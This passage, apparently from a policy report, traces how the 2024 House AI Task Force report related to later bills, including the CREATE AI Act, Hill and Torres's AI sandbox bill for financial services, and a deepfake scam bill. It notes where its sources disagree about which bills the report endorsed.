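The report did not endorse any particular bills, including the AI PLAN Act. Axios reported that the Task Force left them out after disagreements over wording made the effort counterproductive. Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs*, from mid-2025, instead describes the report as having endorsed more than a dozen bills. Don Beyer told GovExec, Nextgov's parent company, that all 24 members had backed 14 specific proposals, though he may have meant an agreement among the members outside the report. The article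 names only one bill in this connection, the CREATE AI Act, which would make a national pool of AI research tools permanent, so it is unclear from the article whether Nunn's bill was among the 14.

Beyer said that some of the 14 bills had cleared their committees in 2024 but never reached the House floor, "for strange but real reasons". By May 2025, members had reintroduced all of them, but no committee had taken them up. He attributed the delay to the House's work on the government funding bill and President Trump's tax and spending package, and hoped for votes later in the year. In February, Kudrin and colleagues had doubted that the report would influence Congress, because the new administration wanted little AI regulation.

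The sandbox recommendation has made some progress, but the idea appeared in a bill first. French Hill and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act on August 5, 2024, less than three weeks after the Working Group report and four months before the Task Force's. Hill led the Working Group and sat on the Task Force, so he may well have carried the idea from one to the other. He reintroduced the bill in 2025 as H.R. 4801, and two senators from each party backed a matching bill, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Chairman Hill Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Promote Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*. By then the Trump administration also favored sandboxes in its AI Action Plan, so it is difficult to credit the Task Force with later developments.

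Hill's bill was probably the one on which the Financial Services Committee split 33 to 19 in May 2026. All 24 members of the Task Force could support a recommendation to consider sandboxes, but the agreement ended when a bill had to specify which rules a regulator may relax and for how long.

Brittany Pettersen's Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act, the study bill on the committee's July 2024 hearing list, also predates the report. Both address deepfake fraud, but the report cannot have prompted the bill.
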